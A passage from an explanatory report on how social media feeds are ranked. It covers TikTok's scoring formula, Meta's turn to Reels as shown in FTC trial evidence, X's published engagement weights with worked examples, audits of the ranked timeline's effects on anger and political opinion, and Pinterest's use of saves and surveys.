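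A new Facebook user with no friends had little to look at, while TikTok collects data about a new user from every swipe. Each video fills the screen and starts automatically, so TikTok can measure how long the user watched every video it showed. A page of thumbnails would provide watch times only for the few videos the user clicked.

TikTok hasn't published its full formula. In December 2021, Ben Smith of the New York Times described a simplified version from an internal document, which TikTok confirmed its engineers had written for non-technical colleagues:

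score = (chance of a like × value of a like) + (chance of a comment × value of a comment) + (expected playing time × value of playing time) + (chance of a play × value of a play)

This formula is a weighted sum, like those other platforms use. It has no term for friendship, so a friend's video ranks higher only if the user is more likely to like it, comment on it or keep watching it. The published version omits the weights, though the ranking depends heavily on them.

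| | Friend's holiday clip | Stranger's cooking clip |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 20% | 5% |
| Chance of a comment | 5% | 0.5% |
| Expected viewing | 4 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Score if a second is worth 0.01 points | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Score if a second is worth 0.05 points | 0.50 | 1.31 |

Giving watch time more weight moves the friend's clip from slightly above the stranger's to far below it. An engineer who increased that weight would move strangers' clips up the feed, perhaps without thinking about who posted them.

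### Reels, Shorts and the retreat of July 2022

Meta's leaders considered content from strangers because TikTok was taking their users' time. In 2019, before TikTok was widely popular in the United States, Meta blamed it for almost a quarter of the time that Instagram had lost over the previous year. By 2021, Meta estimated that TikTok was reducing active users' time on Facebook by 4–7% and on Instagram by 4–5%. Among Facebook users who had downloaded TikTok, the estimated loss was 17–26%. The 2019 estimate predates the monopoly lawsuit against Meta, which gave the company a reason to emphasise a strong rival.

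Meta responded to TikTok with Reels. Adam Mosseri, by then head of Instagram, testified that his teams gave Reels its own tab and added it to the main feed, the Explore page, users' profiles and the tools for making posts. YouTube added a similar format, Shorts. TikTok told Australian regulators that TikTok, Reels and Shorts were "virtually — and deliberately — indistinguishable", and creators often post the same video to all three. TikTok also copied its rivals by adding messaging and tools for finding friends.

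Reels cost Meta money at first because it carried fewer advertisements than the rest of the apps, so Meta earned less from each minute users spent there. Fear of losing users to TikTok can explain why Meta made the change anyway.

In July 2022 many users objected when Instagram tested a version of the app that filled the screen with one photo or video at a time and put more recommended posts into the feed. Kylie Jenner and Kim Kardashian, two of its most followed users, shared a post asking for the old Instagram back. On July 28 Mosseri told Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer that Instagram would end the test and show fewer recommended posts while it improved its recommendations.

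He also said that the usage data for the new design weren't good. The episode is therefore poor evidence that Instagram's leaders would put complaints ahead of metrics, because both counted against the design. The company also still planned to show more recommended posts. The day before, Zuckerberg had told investors that recommendations from accounts people didn't follow made up about 15% of Facebook's feed and slightly more of Instagram's, and that he expected both shares to more than double by the end of 2023.

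### What Americans were looking at by 2025

The records shown at trial compare early 2023 with January 2025.

| United States | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time on friends' content, January 2025 | 17% | 7% |
| Change in that share over two years | Down almost a quarter | Down more than a third |
| Change in the share of time on Reels | More than doubled | More than tripled |
| Friends' posts as a share of the main feed | Under 15% | 5% |

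The 15% covers original posts by friends in Facebook's News Feed. Another Meta document gives 25%, possibly because it includes things that friends reshared.

The figures in the table imply that friends' content took up about 22% of Americans' time on Facebook in early 2023 and more than 10% on Instagram. Friends' content was already a small part of both apps by then, so most of its decline must have come earlier.

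The Instagram figures also suggest that Reels mostly replaced material other than friends' content in those two years. Reels' share of Americans' time on Instagram more than tripled, to over half by January 2025, so it must have risen by more than 33 percentage points. The share for friends' content probably fell by between 4 and 7 points. If Meta counted Reels the same way in both years, most of the time Reels gained came from other material, such as posts by celebrities and creators whom people had chosen to follow. On Instagram in this period, strangers seem to have replaced followed accounts that weren't friends much more than they replaced friends, though much of the public argument has been about strangers replacing friends.

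### The court's six causes

The court attributed the change in both apps to six developments:

1. Smartphones spread from 35% of Americans in 2011 to 91% in 2024. People began to keep up with friends by text, especially in group chats, which often suited them better than broadcasting news to 1,000 acquaintances.
2. Mobile data became faster and cheaper, so people could watch video anywhere without long pauses or a Wi-Fi connection.
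3. Recommendation software improved enough to search a huge stock of videos for one that would interest a particular person more than an update from someone they knew at school.
4. Friend lists went stale. After a decade on Facebook, a user's list was full of people from old summer camps and parties, whose posts had become less interesting.
5. TikTok combined these conditions in an app that showed recommended videos and little else, and Meta copied it to keep its users.
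6. Social norms turned against public posting. People preferred to send things privately, which left Meta with fewer friends' posts to show, and it filled the gap with unconnected content.

Meta had little control over the first two. It contributed more to the fourth than the opinion suggests, if the employee who asked "Is Ranking Good?" in 2018 was right that ranking itself had encouraged people to add friends they barely knew.

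The sixth cause, the change in norms, is hard to separate from the first five, which the court wrote both caused it and were reinforced by it. That describes a loop in which recommended video leaves people less inclined to post, and the shortage of posts leaves more room for recommended video. The court did not need to work out how much each part contributed, because it was deciding which companies Meta competed with.

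### The FTC's case that Meta neglected friends

The FTC argued that Meta had let friend sharing decline because it faced no serious competition there. Users told Meta in surveys that they wanted to see more from their friends, and in a competitive market, a company that ignored them would lose them to a rival. According to the FTC, Meta instead underinvested in friends' posts and put its effort into video, where it did have competition.

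The FTC also denied that adding video had changed what Facebook and Instagram were for. Its *Post-Trial Memorandum* (2025) compared Meta to the only supermarket in a town. If the supermarket starts selling pet food, it will compete with pet shops, but it will keep its power over groceries because pet shops don't sell them. This holds even if pet food makes up a growing share of what people buy there. Zuckerberg had testified that connecting with friends and family was still one of the core purposes of both apps. The FTC added that Americans still saw more than a billion posts about friends and family on Meta's apps every day.

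A billion posts a day is only about four per person, given that Facebook alone has 240 million active users in the United States. Those four posts could still be the main reason someone opens the app, and time spent can't show whether they are.

Meta replied that people had stopped posting, and the court agreed, relying on two internal presentations. One, from Instagram, called it "unlikely" that the ranking algorithm was why friends' posts made up less of people's feeds, and said the company was running out of friends' posts to show. The other, from Facebook, said that with public posting in decline, it was "almost impossible" to show more friends' posts in the feed.

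The court also thought that the theory made no economic sense. If friends' posts kept people on the apps, a company that sells advertising would have good reason to show them, and Meta was earning less from Reels. The FTC replied that Reels carried fewer advertisements because Meta faced competition in short video but none in friend sharing. That would explain the difference in advertising but not why Meta would push people from the more profitable activity to the less profitable one, so the court's reasoning on this point is strong.

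It is weaker on what users wanted. The FTC had pointed out that people's opinion of Facebook and Instagram was falling. Curtis Cobb, who ran Meta's surveys, testified that these scores mainly reflected the company's reputation, and the record partly supports him. Scores rose when Zuckerberg announced that he would give away much of his wealth, which did not change the apps. But Cobb's explanation is not a reason to dismiss a survey that asks people whether they want more posts from friends, because that question is about the product. To answer it, the court turned to experiments.

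### Experiments with the mix

Facebook raised the amount of friends' content in some users' feeds by 20% and lowered it by 20% in others'. The time users spent on Facebook hardly changed in either group. The court took this as a sign that people don't want more posts from friends, even if they say in surveys that they do.

The change was small in absolute terms. If friends wrote 15 of every 100 posts at the time, one group saw 18 posts from friends and the other saw 12. The result doesn't show what would happen in a feed where friends wrote 60.

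A flat result is also what one would expect from a system that Meta had already tuned for time. Let m be the share of friends' posts and T(m) the time people spend. If engineers have found the mix m* that makes T as large as possible, the curve is level at that point:

T′(m*) = 0

The experiment is equally consistent with people caring little about friends' posts and with people caring a lot about them when the feed already contains about as many as will hold their attention. In the second case, showing slightly more or fewer friends' posts would barely reduce the attention people give the feed, although a large change might reduce it a great deal.

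The result is also awkward for Meta because the same presentation called an increase in friends' posts "almost impossible". Users had asked for more from their friends, and in the test Facebook gave them a fifth more with almost no loss in time spent. Perhaps it could find enough posts for a test group but not for everyone, year after year, as posting continued to fall. Even so, the test doesn't establish either of two separate defences, that people don't want more posts from friends or that Facebook can't supply them.

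In Meta's experiment, Reels had a much larger effect. Instagram withheld Reels from a control group while most users got it. Those with Reels spent 48% more time on the app, opened it over 10% more often and were about 5% less likely to stop using it. Mosseri called the result "insane" and said he could think of nothing else that had changed time spent by nearly as much. By comparison, Facebook users who see no ads spend only 7% more time there. A similar test of Reels on Facebook gave similar results.

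Time spent would be weak evidence by itself that people preferred the app with Reels, as YouTube had learned from watch time. The other two measures are more persuasive, because people have to choose each time to open an app or keep using it. But the 48% probably overstates what the format added, because creators were by then putting much of their work into Reels. People in the control group lost that work without getting the photos and longer videos that the same creators might have made if Reels hadn't existed.

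The trial figures for friends' content are shares of time, so they can fall even if people spend as long on friends' posts as before. Suppose someone spends 3 of 30 daily minutes on friends' posts, or 10%. If Reels increases the total by 48%, to 44.4 minutes, the same 3 minutes make up less than 7%, a drop of about a third. This effect may explain some of the decline in the court's figures.

Meta's expert witness, the economist John List, tracked the phones of 6,000 people for four weeks and then paid some of them $4 for every hour they cut from their use of Facebook or Instagram. They cut their use by about two-thirds, and more of the freed time went to YouTube than to any other app. List also compared each app's share of the freed time with its share of people's time before the payments, since a popular app would pick up some extra minutes anyway. Among people paid to use Facebook less,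 Instagram's share of the freed time was 4 times what its earlier popularity would predict. The figure was 2.7 for TikTok, 2.1 for YouTube and 1.9 for Snapchat.

List's findings are convincing evidence that Meta competes with TikTok and YouTube for people's spare time. They are weaker evidence that those apps can replace Facebook and Instagram for keeping up with friends. People paid by the hour to use Meta's apps less will give up the time they value least, and can keep the few minutes they spend on news of friends and family. The findings may therefore show only that people will go elsewhere for the uses they value least.

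### Did ranking for time reduce posting?

Personal posting on Facebook was already falling before 2018, so Reels can't have started the decline. Meta also couldn't have restored the old feed by changing a few ranking weights, because many of the posts that once filled it had moved to group chats.

This shows that Meta wasn't hiding a plentiful supply of friends' posts, but not whether its ranking helped shrink that supply. According to the Instagram presentation, ranking was an unlikely reason for friends making up less of the feed, and the decline happened because fewer of their posts were available. But ranking could itself cause that shortage over several years. People post partly for the response they get. When a feed fills with professional video, a friend's photo reaches fewer people and gets fewer likes, and the friend may not bother posting next time. Facebook staff had relied on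 part of this mechanism when they set the weights for "meaningful social interactions".

The 20% test could hardly have detected such an effect. Suppose that 1% of users were in the group that saw more friends' posts. Someone with 200 friends would have two in that group. If those two saw her posts 20% more often, her total audience would grow by

0.01 × 20% = 0.2%

That does not lead anyone to start posting again. To measure the effect on posting, Facebook would have had to change the feed for whole circles of friends at once and count their posts over many months. The opinion describes no such experiment, and it reports only time spent for the experiment Facebook did run.

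The evidence is best explained by the decline in friends' posts and the rise of recommended video each contributing to the other. Texting and ageing friend lists reduced the supply of friends' posts, and ranking probably contributed somewhat. This left Meta with space, which it filled with whatever held people longest. Friends' remaining posts then had to compete with the best of millions of videos, which plausibly discouraged posting further, though the size of that effect is unknown and could be small.

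The executives' role is easier to establish. In 2018 Zuckerberg said he would accept people spending less time on Facebook in order to prioritize friends. By 2025 the court described Meta's goal as getting users to spend as much time on its apps as possible. Under heavy pressure from a competitor, Meta's leaders deliberately rebuilt both apps around Reels, knowing that it consisted of strangers' videos and would reduce revenue at first.

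The ruling also leaves the FTC's complaint about earlier years open, because the law required the FTC to prove that Meta had a monopoly at the time of the trial. The court allowed that friend-sharing apps might have been a separate market in 2012, 2014 or even 2020. If they were, Meta faced less competition in the years when posting began to fall. Nobody has tested what a stronger rival would have done to keep people posting.

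### Recommendation models and generated video, 2025 to 2026

Meta has since reported steady increases in the time people spend on its apps. Zuckerberg credited better recommendations with raising time spent on Facebook by 5% and on Instagram by 6% in the second quarter of 2025, according to Axios's *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat* (2025). That October, Meta (2025) credited its recommendations with another 5% increase on Facebook and said that people were spending over 30% more time on Instagram video than a year earlier. By then Reels, which had once cost the company revenue, was generating it at an annual rate of more than $50 billion.

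In July 2026, Meta (2026) told investors that time spent on Instagram had grown by a double-digit percentage in a year. It attributed most of that growth to changes to recommendations in the feed and in Reels. Time spent on Facebook video was up 9%. These figures don't separate friends' posts from strangers'. Growth in the number of users probably explains only a little of the increase. In October 2026, KSAT's *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (2026) reported that 3.64 billion people a day were using at least one of Meta's apps, 3% more than a year before.

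Meta now uses a large language model to label every public post and Reel on Instagram by topic, tone and other qualities, and the ranking system can use these labels along with people's behaviour. Meta is also developing recommenders built on language models from the start, and models that would choose posts and advertisements together. New material also spreads faster. Over half of the recommended posts in Instagram's feed are less than a day old, more than double the share a year earlier.

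The gains from any one of these changes are small. The change Meta called its largest single ranking improvement to Reels raised Instagram visits by 0.15%, while adding Reels had raised them by over 10%. Meta described the accompanying growth in reshares and time spent as a strong sign that it was matching people with better content. Goodrow said something similar about watch time at YouTube in 2012.

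Users can also now describe what they want to see in ordinary words, through Instagram's "Your Algo" page or a similar Facebook tool named "Shape Your Feed". Meta said that over 80% of the people who engaged with it kept using it. Those people had sought out a control, so the figure is weak evidence about other users. A tool of this kind could let users ask for more posts from friends, but the supply would still depend on how much those friends post.

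In September 2025 Meta launched Vibes, a feed of short AI-generated videos in its Meta AI app. PYMNTS's *Meta Flags Bigger 2026 AI Buildout as ‘Superintelligence’ Drive Accelerates* reported management's claims that retention looked good, that use was growing every week and that people were making over ten times as many images and videos in the app as before. Meta gave no figures for the first two claims, and the third is about what people made, which may be very different from what they watched.

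Zuckerberg's plans go well beyond a separate app. On the July 2026 call, he described two existing pools of content, one from friends and followed accounts and the other from creators people don't follow. Meta's new image and video models would add a third, a "nearly infinite universe of personalized content". The shortage of posts that Meta cited in court wouldn't limit this pool, since the company could generate videos to fill any gap in a user's feed. This was still a forecast, and Meta attributed most of the growth in time spent that it reported on the same call to better ranking of Instagram's feed and Reels.

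## Twitter and X: a feed whose scoring was published and tested

Until 2016, Twitter showed people the newest posts from the accounts they followed. It then introduced a ranked timeline, which became the default, though users could still choose chronological order. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found that 76% of the American users they recruited in the summer of 2023 had been using the ranked feed.

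Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and renamed it X the following July. The company has since published the weights in its value model, whereas Facebook's became public through a leak. Researchers also measured how the ranking changed real users' feeds in 2023, which allows at least a rough comparison between the formula and its results.

### The weights of 2023

At the end of March 2023, Twitter published much of its ranking code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. Social Media Today reported that Twitter withheld its training data and "model weights", the numbers its neural networks had learned. But readers soon found another kind of weights, the values Twitter assigned to each predicted action. Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, found them in a file describing the main ranking model and said the formula was very similar to Facebook's "meaningful social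 interactions".

*How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* gives a like a weight of 0.5 and a reply 13.5, or 27 times as much. A reply that the post's author then answered had a weight of 75. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* also lists weights of −74 for negative feedback and −369 for a report.

Even after Twitter published the code, people disagreed about how much each kind of engagement counted. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reported that a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, double the other figure. Twitter may have changed the weight between the two readings. A list posted by Peter Yang gave likes a 30x boost and replies only 1x, the opposite of what Allen had found. Yang's numbers probably came from a different part of the system.

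The release also left out most of what determines a feed. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* argues that data matter much more than code, because the training data contain the patterns of behaviour that the models learn. Two different algorithms trained on the same data will usually behave more alike than the same algorithm trained on two different datasets.

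### What later releases added

Musk had promised to keep the 2023 code up to date, but X never did, according to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reported that he pledged in January 2026 to publish new code every four weeks. X then released a new system built on the design of Grok, the language model made by Musk's company xAI. The system predicts what users will do from their past actions, and X (2026) said in the notes to its May release that it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature". The system still multiplied its predictions by weights, but X published the formula without the weights' values and released only a miniature version of the model.

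In July Musk promised to open-source the whole codebase. Hutchinson (2026), in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, noted that his earlier offers of transparency had fallen short. The August 13 release was much fuller and included the working weights, the filters and the code that trains the ranking model. Outside researchers trained and ran the scoring system before the release, according to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026).

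*Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"; Antipov, 2026) lists the main weights, which can be compared with those of 2023.

| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost (retweet) | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the author answers | 75 | Not in X's May list |
| Sharing by copied link | Not listed | 20 |
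| Negative feedback | −74 | −43.2 for "not interested", −31.2 for a block, −58.8 for a mute |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

Each weight multiplies the chance that a particular viewer will act, not the number of people who already have. Some readers instead divided the report weight of 234 by the like weight of 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. The next day X added a comment to the code explaining the error. The chance of a report is on average more than a thousand times smaller than the chance of a like, so on a typical post the report term subtracts less than half of what the like term adds. Replies are also rarer than likes, so although a reply's weight is 27 times a like's, replies didn't count 27 times as much in practice.

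X adjusts the scores after adding them up. It multiplies scores for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, and it reduces repeated posts by one author. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post whose author read the code with the help of AI, gives multipliers of 62.5%, 43.75% and 34% for the second, third and fourth posts. They fit the formula

multiplier = 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5^n

where n is the number of the author's posts already placed. The system can also lift one post by a little-known author to around the fifteenth place in the feed. These rules affect whose posts appear but take no account of whether a post is angry or kind.

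Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X still withholds the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, because it says spammers would exploit them. X supplied synthetic data for experiments rather than records of real users. An outsider can therefore check how X turns predictions into a score, but not what it would have predicted for a given person. The weights also don't reveal which company-level metric X's managers used to choose them.

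### A post that starts an argument

The weights matter most for posts that attract many replies and also some disapproval. Suppose the system has to order a holiday photo and a provocative political claim, with these invented predictions for one user:

| Predicted action | Holiday photo | Provocative claim |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 10% | 3% |
| Repost | 1% | 1% |
| Reply | 0.5% | 3% |
| Reply that the author answers | 0.1% | 0.5% |
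| "Not interested" | 0.05% | 0.3% |
| Report | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| **Score with the 2023 weights** | **0.16** | **0.55** |
| **Score with the 2026 weights** | **0.06** | **0.02** |

With the 2023 weights, the claim easily ranks first. Its replies, including those the author answers, add 0.78 to its score, while the penalties for annoying people subtract only 0.26. A reply that the author answered had the highest weight of any action, so authors could raise their scores by provoking people and then arguing with them.

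With the 2026 weights and the same predictions, the photo ranks above the claim, because replies add only 0.15 to the claim's score and the penalties almost cancel that. But X also has a bonus that raises the weight of a reply from 5 to 20 when the post is original and the user and its author follow each other. If both posts qualify, the claim ranks first again, with a score of 0.47 to the photo's 0.14. X presumably meant the bonus to encourage conversation between friends, but it applies equally to friendly and angry replies.

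The example leaves out sharing and viewing time, and different predictions would give different results. It still shows that X could make quarrels rank higher or lower by editing a few numbers in a configuration file.

### Seconds without regret

Musk has said that X should maximise "unregretted user-seconds", meaning time on the site that people don't later wish they had spent otherwise. Taken literally, this would require a score something like

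unregretted seconds = expected seconds × (1 − chance of regret)

A post that someone views for 60 seconds with a 50% chance of regret would score 30, and one that the same person views for 40 seconds with a 10% chance of regret would score 36. YouTube's "valued watchtime" works on the same principle.

X's published formula adds 0.004 to a post's score for each second a user is predicted to spend looking at it, so the 60-second post would get 0.24 and the 40-second post 0.16, the reverse of the order above. No published term measures regret. The closest are the predictions that a user will press "not interested", mute, block or report, which capture immediate dislike. Someone who spends an hour arguing and regrets it the next morning may never press any of those buttons, but her many replies will raise the scores of similar posts.

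X may measure regret through surveys. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the code reserves the twelfth place in the feed for an occasional survey, and X could use the answers to decide which changes to launch. But neither that account nor Antipov's describes the answers as part of the score.

### The audit of February 2023

Smitha Milli and colleagues tested Twitter's ranking a few weeks before the company first published its code. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, they compared the ranked timeline with a chronological one for 806 users. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, which limited their freedom to pick favorable results afterwards.

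The researchers recruited participants through CloudResearch Connect, a site that pays people to take part in studies. Participants were adults in the United States who used Chrome, visited Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person, hiding the page so that nobody saw them early. At the same moment, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

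The table gives the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings of the chronological tweets varied.

| Outcome | Ranked compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Hostility toward the other political side | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
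| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations would make the average ranked tweet angrier than about 68% of chronological ones. The increase in hostility was about half as large. Readers also felt slightly happier after ranked tweets, so the ranking raised every emotion the researchers measured, but it raised anger most.

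Overall, people liked the ranked tweets very slightly better than the chronological ones. For political tweets, however, they preferred the chronological selection to the one the ranking had chosen to suit them. Twitter's tests showed that people spent more time with the ranked timeline, so a team using engagement as its only measure of preference would have concluded that they preferred it.

The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a national election survey, and they judged tweets in a questionnaire instead of scrolling past them. Both differences could affect the size of the results. The results were similar when the researchers had the language model GPT-4 judge the tweets' content, so the findings on anger and hostility don't depend only on how participants read the tweets. The chronological timeline is also an imperfect baseline, because years of ranking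 had already influenced whom users followed and what they wrote. If users had learned to write angrier tweets, the audit probably understates the long-term effect of ranking.

A later study reached a similar conclusion using a different measure. Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues surveyed 715 X users about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism, and scored the posts in their feeds on the same scale (Stanford HAI, *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You*, 2026). Posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to get into the ranked feed than posts that agreed with them. The researchers attribute this to people engaging more with posts they disagree with.

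### Ranking by what users say they want

Milli and colleagues then simulated a different timeline. For each participant, they took the roughly 20 tweets already rated and scored each tweet 1 if the person wanted to see others like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not. They kept the ten tweets with the highest scores and broke ties at random.

The resulting timeline, based on readers' stated preferences, was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than Twitter's ranking. Nearly all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. Hostility fell because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The two timelines did not differ significantly in how they made readers feel about either side.

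A platform that ranked this way might therefore show people a calmer feed with fewer views they disagree with. The reduction in opposing views could be smaller in a real system. The simulation chose from only 20 tweets, about half of them selected by Twitter for engagement, so few may have been civil posts by opponents. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, they greatly reduced attacks on the other side without adding tweets from the reader's own side. That version requires judging which tweets are hostile as well as recording what users want.

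### Switching the feed on and off

Gauthier and colleagues tested whether X's feed changes people's opinions over time, which can't be measured by rating individual tweets. They ran the experiment between July and September 2023, without X's involvement. They recruited active American users through the survey company YouGov, assigned them at random to the ranked or the chronological feed, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main sample was the 4,965 people who finished.

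The effects depended on which feed people had used before. Among the roughly 1,200 people who had used the chronological feed, those who switched to ranking were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans considered important, such as immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, they moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Their party allegiance and dislike of the other party didn't change.

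Switching the ranking off had no comparable effect on the roughly 3,760 people who had been using it. The researchers attribute this to people following accounts the ranking shows them and continuing to follow them after it is turned off. Those who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, and their chronological feeds would then have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts. This may also be why Meta's 2020 experiments with academics found no political effect from turning ranking off.

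Data from a browser extension, which 784 participants ran at the start, show what the ranking promoted.

| Type of post | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| By news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| By political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| By entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

The fall in news was the largest of these changes, though the political results attracted more attention. Posts in the ranked feed also averaged 722 comments, compared with 145 in the chronological feed.

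Because feeds were assigned at random, this is strong evidence that the ranked feed moved the opinions of people who switched to it. The explanation for the asymmetry is less certain. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and heavier users of X, and although the researchers adjusted for such traits, they couldn't rule out differences in personality. The data on followed accounts cover fewer than 600 of the people who started on the chronological feed. The effects also seem to come mainly from Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to be sure. Most participants self-reported whether they had stayed on the assigned feed.

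The finding that dislike of the other party didn't change also needs qualification. Gauthier and colleagues cite another independent experiment, in which a browser extension moved posts expressing partisan animosity up or down within X's ranked feed, and this did change how people felt about the other party. Moving one kind of content may have a stronger effect than switching between two feeds that differ in many ways.

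### Engagement weights or the owner

The audit and the Nature experiment both compared the whole ranked feed with a chronological one. The ranked feed includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, engagement weights and anything else the company added. Neither study changed any of the weights, so how much each part contributed has to be inferred.

The engagement weights are a good explanation for why the audit found more anger in the ranked timeline. The formula published in 2023 gave replies a heavy weight, and angry posts attract replies. The formula could therefore promote angry posts without having a term for anger, and without anyone at Twitter wanting that result.

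The conservative lean is harder to explain. An earlier study found that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content after its introduction in 2016, years before Musk took over, which counts against attributing the whole lean to him. The 2023 ranking also promoted activists on both sides by similar amounts, 3.1 percentage points for liberals and 2.8 for conservatives, as one would expect if it were selecting posts that provoke a response. Yet users who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists but not liberal ones. On this evidence, part of the political effect came from how users reacted to a feed that promoted both sides.

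The 2023 code did include some interventions, among them a boost of two to four times that Yang lists for subscribers to Twitter Blue, the paid service. The company chose this boost to sell reach and did not base it on predicted engagement. If subscribers leaned to one side politically, the boost would have tilted the feed even with neutral weights. By August 2026 the five adjustments listed in *A Like Is Worth 0.5* no longer included one for subscribers.

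*Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm* records that readers of the 2023 code also found labels for posts by Republicans, by Democrats and by Musk himself, whose label was "author_is_elon". The labels are suggestive, but they don't establish that Musk's posts got special treatment, because a company can use such labels only to measure how a change affects each group. Proof would require a rule that used the label to change his posts' scores, or an experiment showing that they ranked higher than their predicted engagement warranted.

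The experiment ended almost a year before Musk endorsed Trump in July 2024, so it can't show whether he intervened after that. X's new "Under the Hood" tool lets some users download the labels that may have limited the visibility of their accounts and posts. X keeps the models that predict violations private, so these users can see that it applied a label but can't check why.

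## Pinterest: ranking on signals other than engagement

YouTube, Facebook and X added corrections to scores that still mainly predicted engagement. Pinterest's leaders say they went further. People use Pinterest to find images, called pins, and save them to collections called boards, often to plan a room, a meal or a craft project. If metrics shape content, a new metric should have changed what Pinterest carries, and the company's results should give some idea of how the change affected its business.

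### The car crash and the save button

Bill Ready, Pinterest's chief executive, compares the problem with engagement ranking to a car crash. People can't look away from a crash, so a system that learns from what they look at will show them more. But if asked afterwards whether they wanted to see another, most would say "Goodness no". Search Engine Land's *Pinterest shares algorithm insights as it shifts focus to non-engagement signals* quotes the comparison from a company post. Pinterest's *A better internet is possible* adds that ranking for views is good at finding divisive material that keeps people hooked. The company says it tunes its own system to "inspired actions" such as saves.

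Ready probably had commercial reasons as well as moral ones, since advertisers generally prefer to appear beside uncontentious content, such as kitchen designs, rather than arguments. At Cannes Lions, the advertising industry's festival, he and his marketing chief, Andréa Mallard, launched a pledge to make the internet healthier for young people. In *Join us in signing the Inspired Internet Pledge*, Pinterest appealed to the people and platforms "who fund the internet".

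Saves weren't a new signal, though. *Related Pins at Pinterest* (2017) describes a system that already ordered pins to maximise the chance of a save, which its engineers called their "target engagement metric". A year later, *Demystifying Core Ranking in Pinterest Image Search* (2018) gave the formula behind the training data for search:

label of a pin = sum over all actions of (weight of the action × count of the action)

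The actions included clicks, saves, comments and hiding a pin. The engineers called the result an "engagement-based quality label", so in 2018 Pinterest was still inferring quality from engagement.

Saving a pin takes more thought than pausing over it and usually means the person has a use for it. But saving is still an action the platform counts, and Cunningham and colleagues class bookmarking as "high-intent" engagement. Of the signals Pinterest advertises, only survey answers and hand-assigned quality labels are not engagement. Pinterest also ranked on saves long before Ready's campaign, so there is no clear date for a before-and-after comparison of its content.

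### How a survey answer enters the score

A quality label belongs to the pin and is the same for every viewer, whereas a survey prediction depends on who is looking. Both can join the usual weighted sum:

score = (weights × predicted actions) + (weight × predicted chance of a good survey answer) + (weight × quality)

Suppose a close-up (a tap to see a pin in detail) has a weight of 1, a save 5, a good survey answer 0.2, and quality 0.1. The predictions in this example are invented.

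| | Car crash | Bookshelf design |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a close-up | 30% | 12% |
| Chance of a save | 1% | 4% |
| Chance of a good survey answer | 15% | 60% |
| Quality, from 0 to 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Score from actions only | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| Score with survey and quality | 0.40 | 0.52 |

The survey and quality terms put the bookshelf first. Doubling the weight of a save, without any survey or label, would produce the same two scores. A platform can therefore get some of the benefit of "non-engagement" ranking just by optimizing for a better kind of engagement.

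As at YouTube, a model has to predict most of the survey answers. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers, so they explain only about 4% of the variation. A model this weak will often be wrong about a single pin, but it can still improve the feed when there are thousands of candidates to choose from. If predictions and answers both follow a bell curve, the 10% of items with the highest predictions would get real answers averaging about 0.35 standard deviations above the mean.

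Surveys can be more representative than likes because a platform can question a random sample of users, while likes come disproportionately from a small, active group. But the answers depend heavily on the wording. People will call almost anything "worth your time", and they answer "Do you like this post?" differently from "Is this post good for the world?" Practitioners told Cunningham and colleagues that a company can experiment until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial demotion. The company's own judgement can then look like a user preference. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose the "good for the world" question because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation.

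### What the home feed optimised in 2026

In April 2026 Pinterest's engineers described how they assemble the home feed. The earlier stages "mostly optimize for certain positive actions (e.g., saves)", they said, as quoted by Social Media Today, and a final stage chooses a good combination of pins. The engineers said that showing people more of what they just looked at raises engagement briefly, but the effect soon turns negative.

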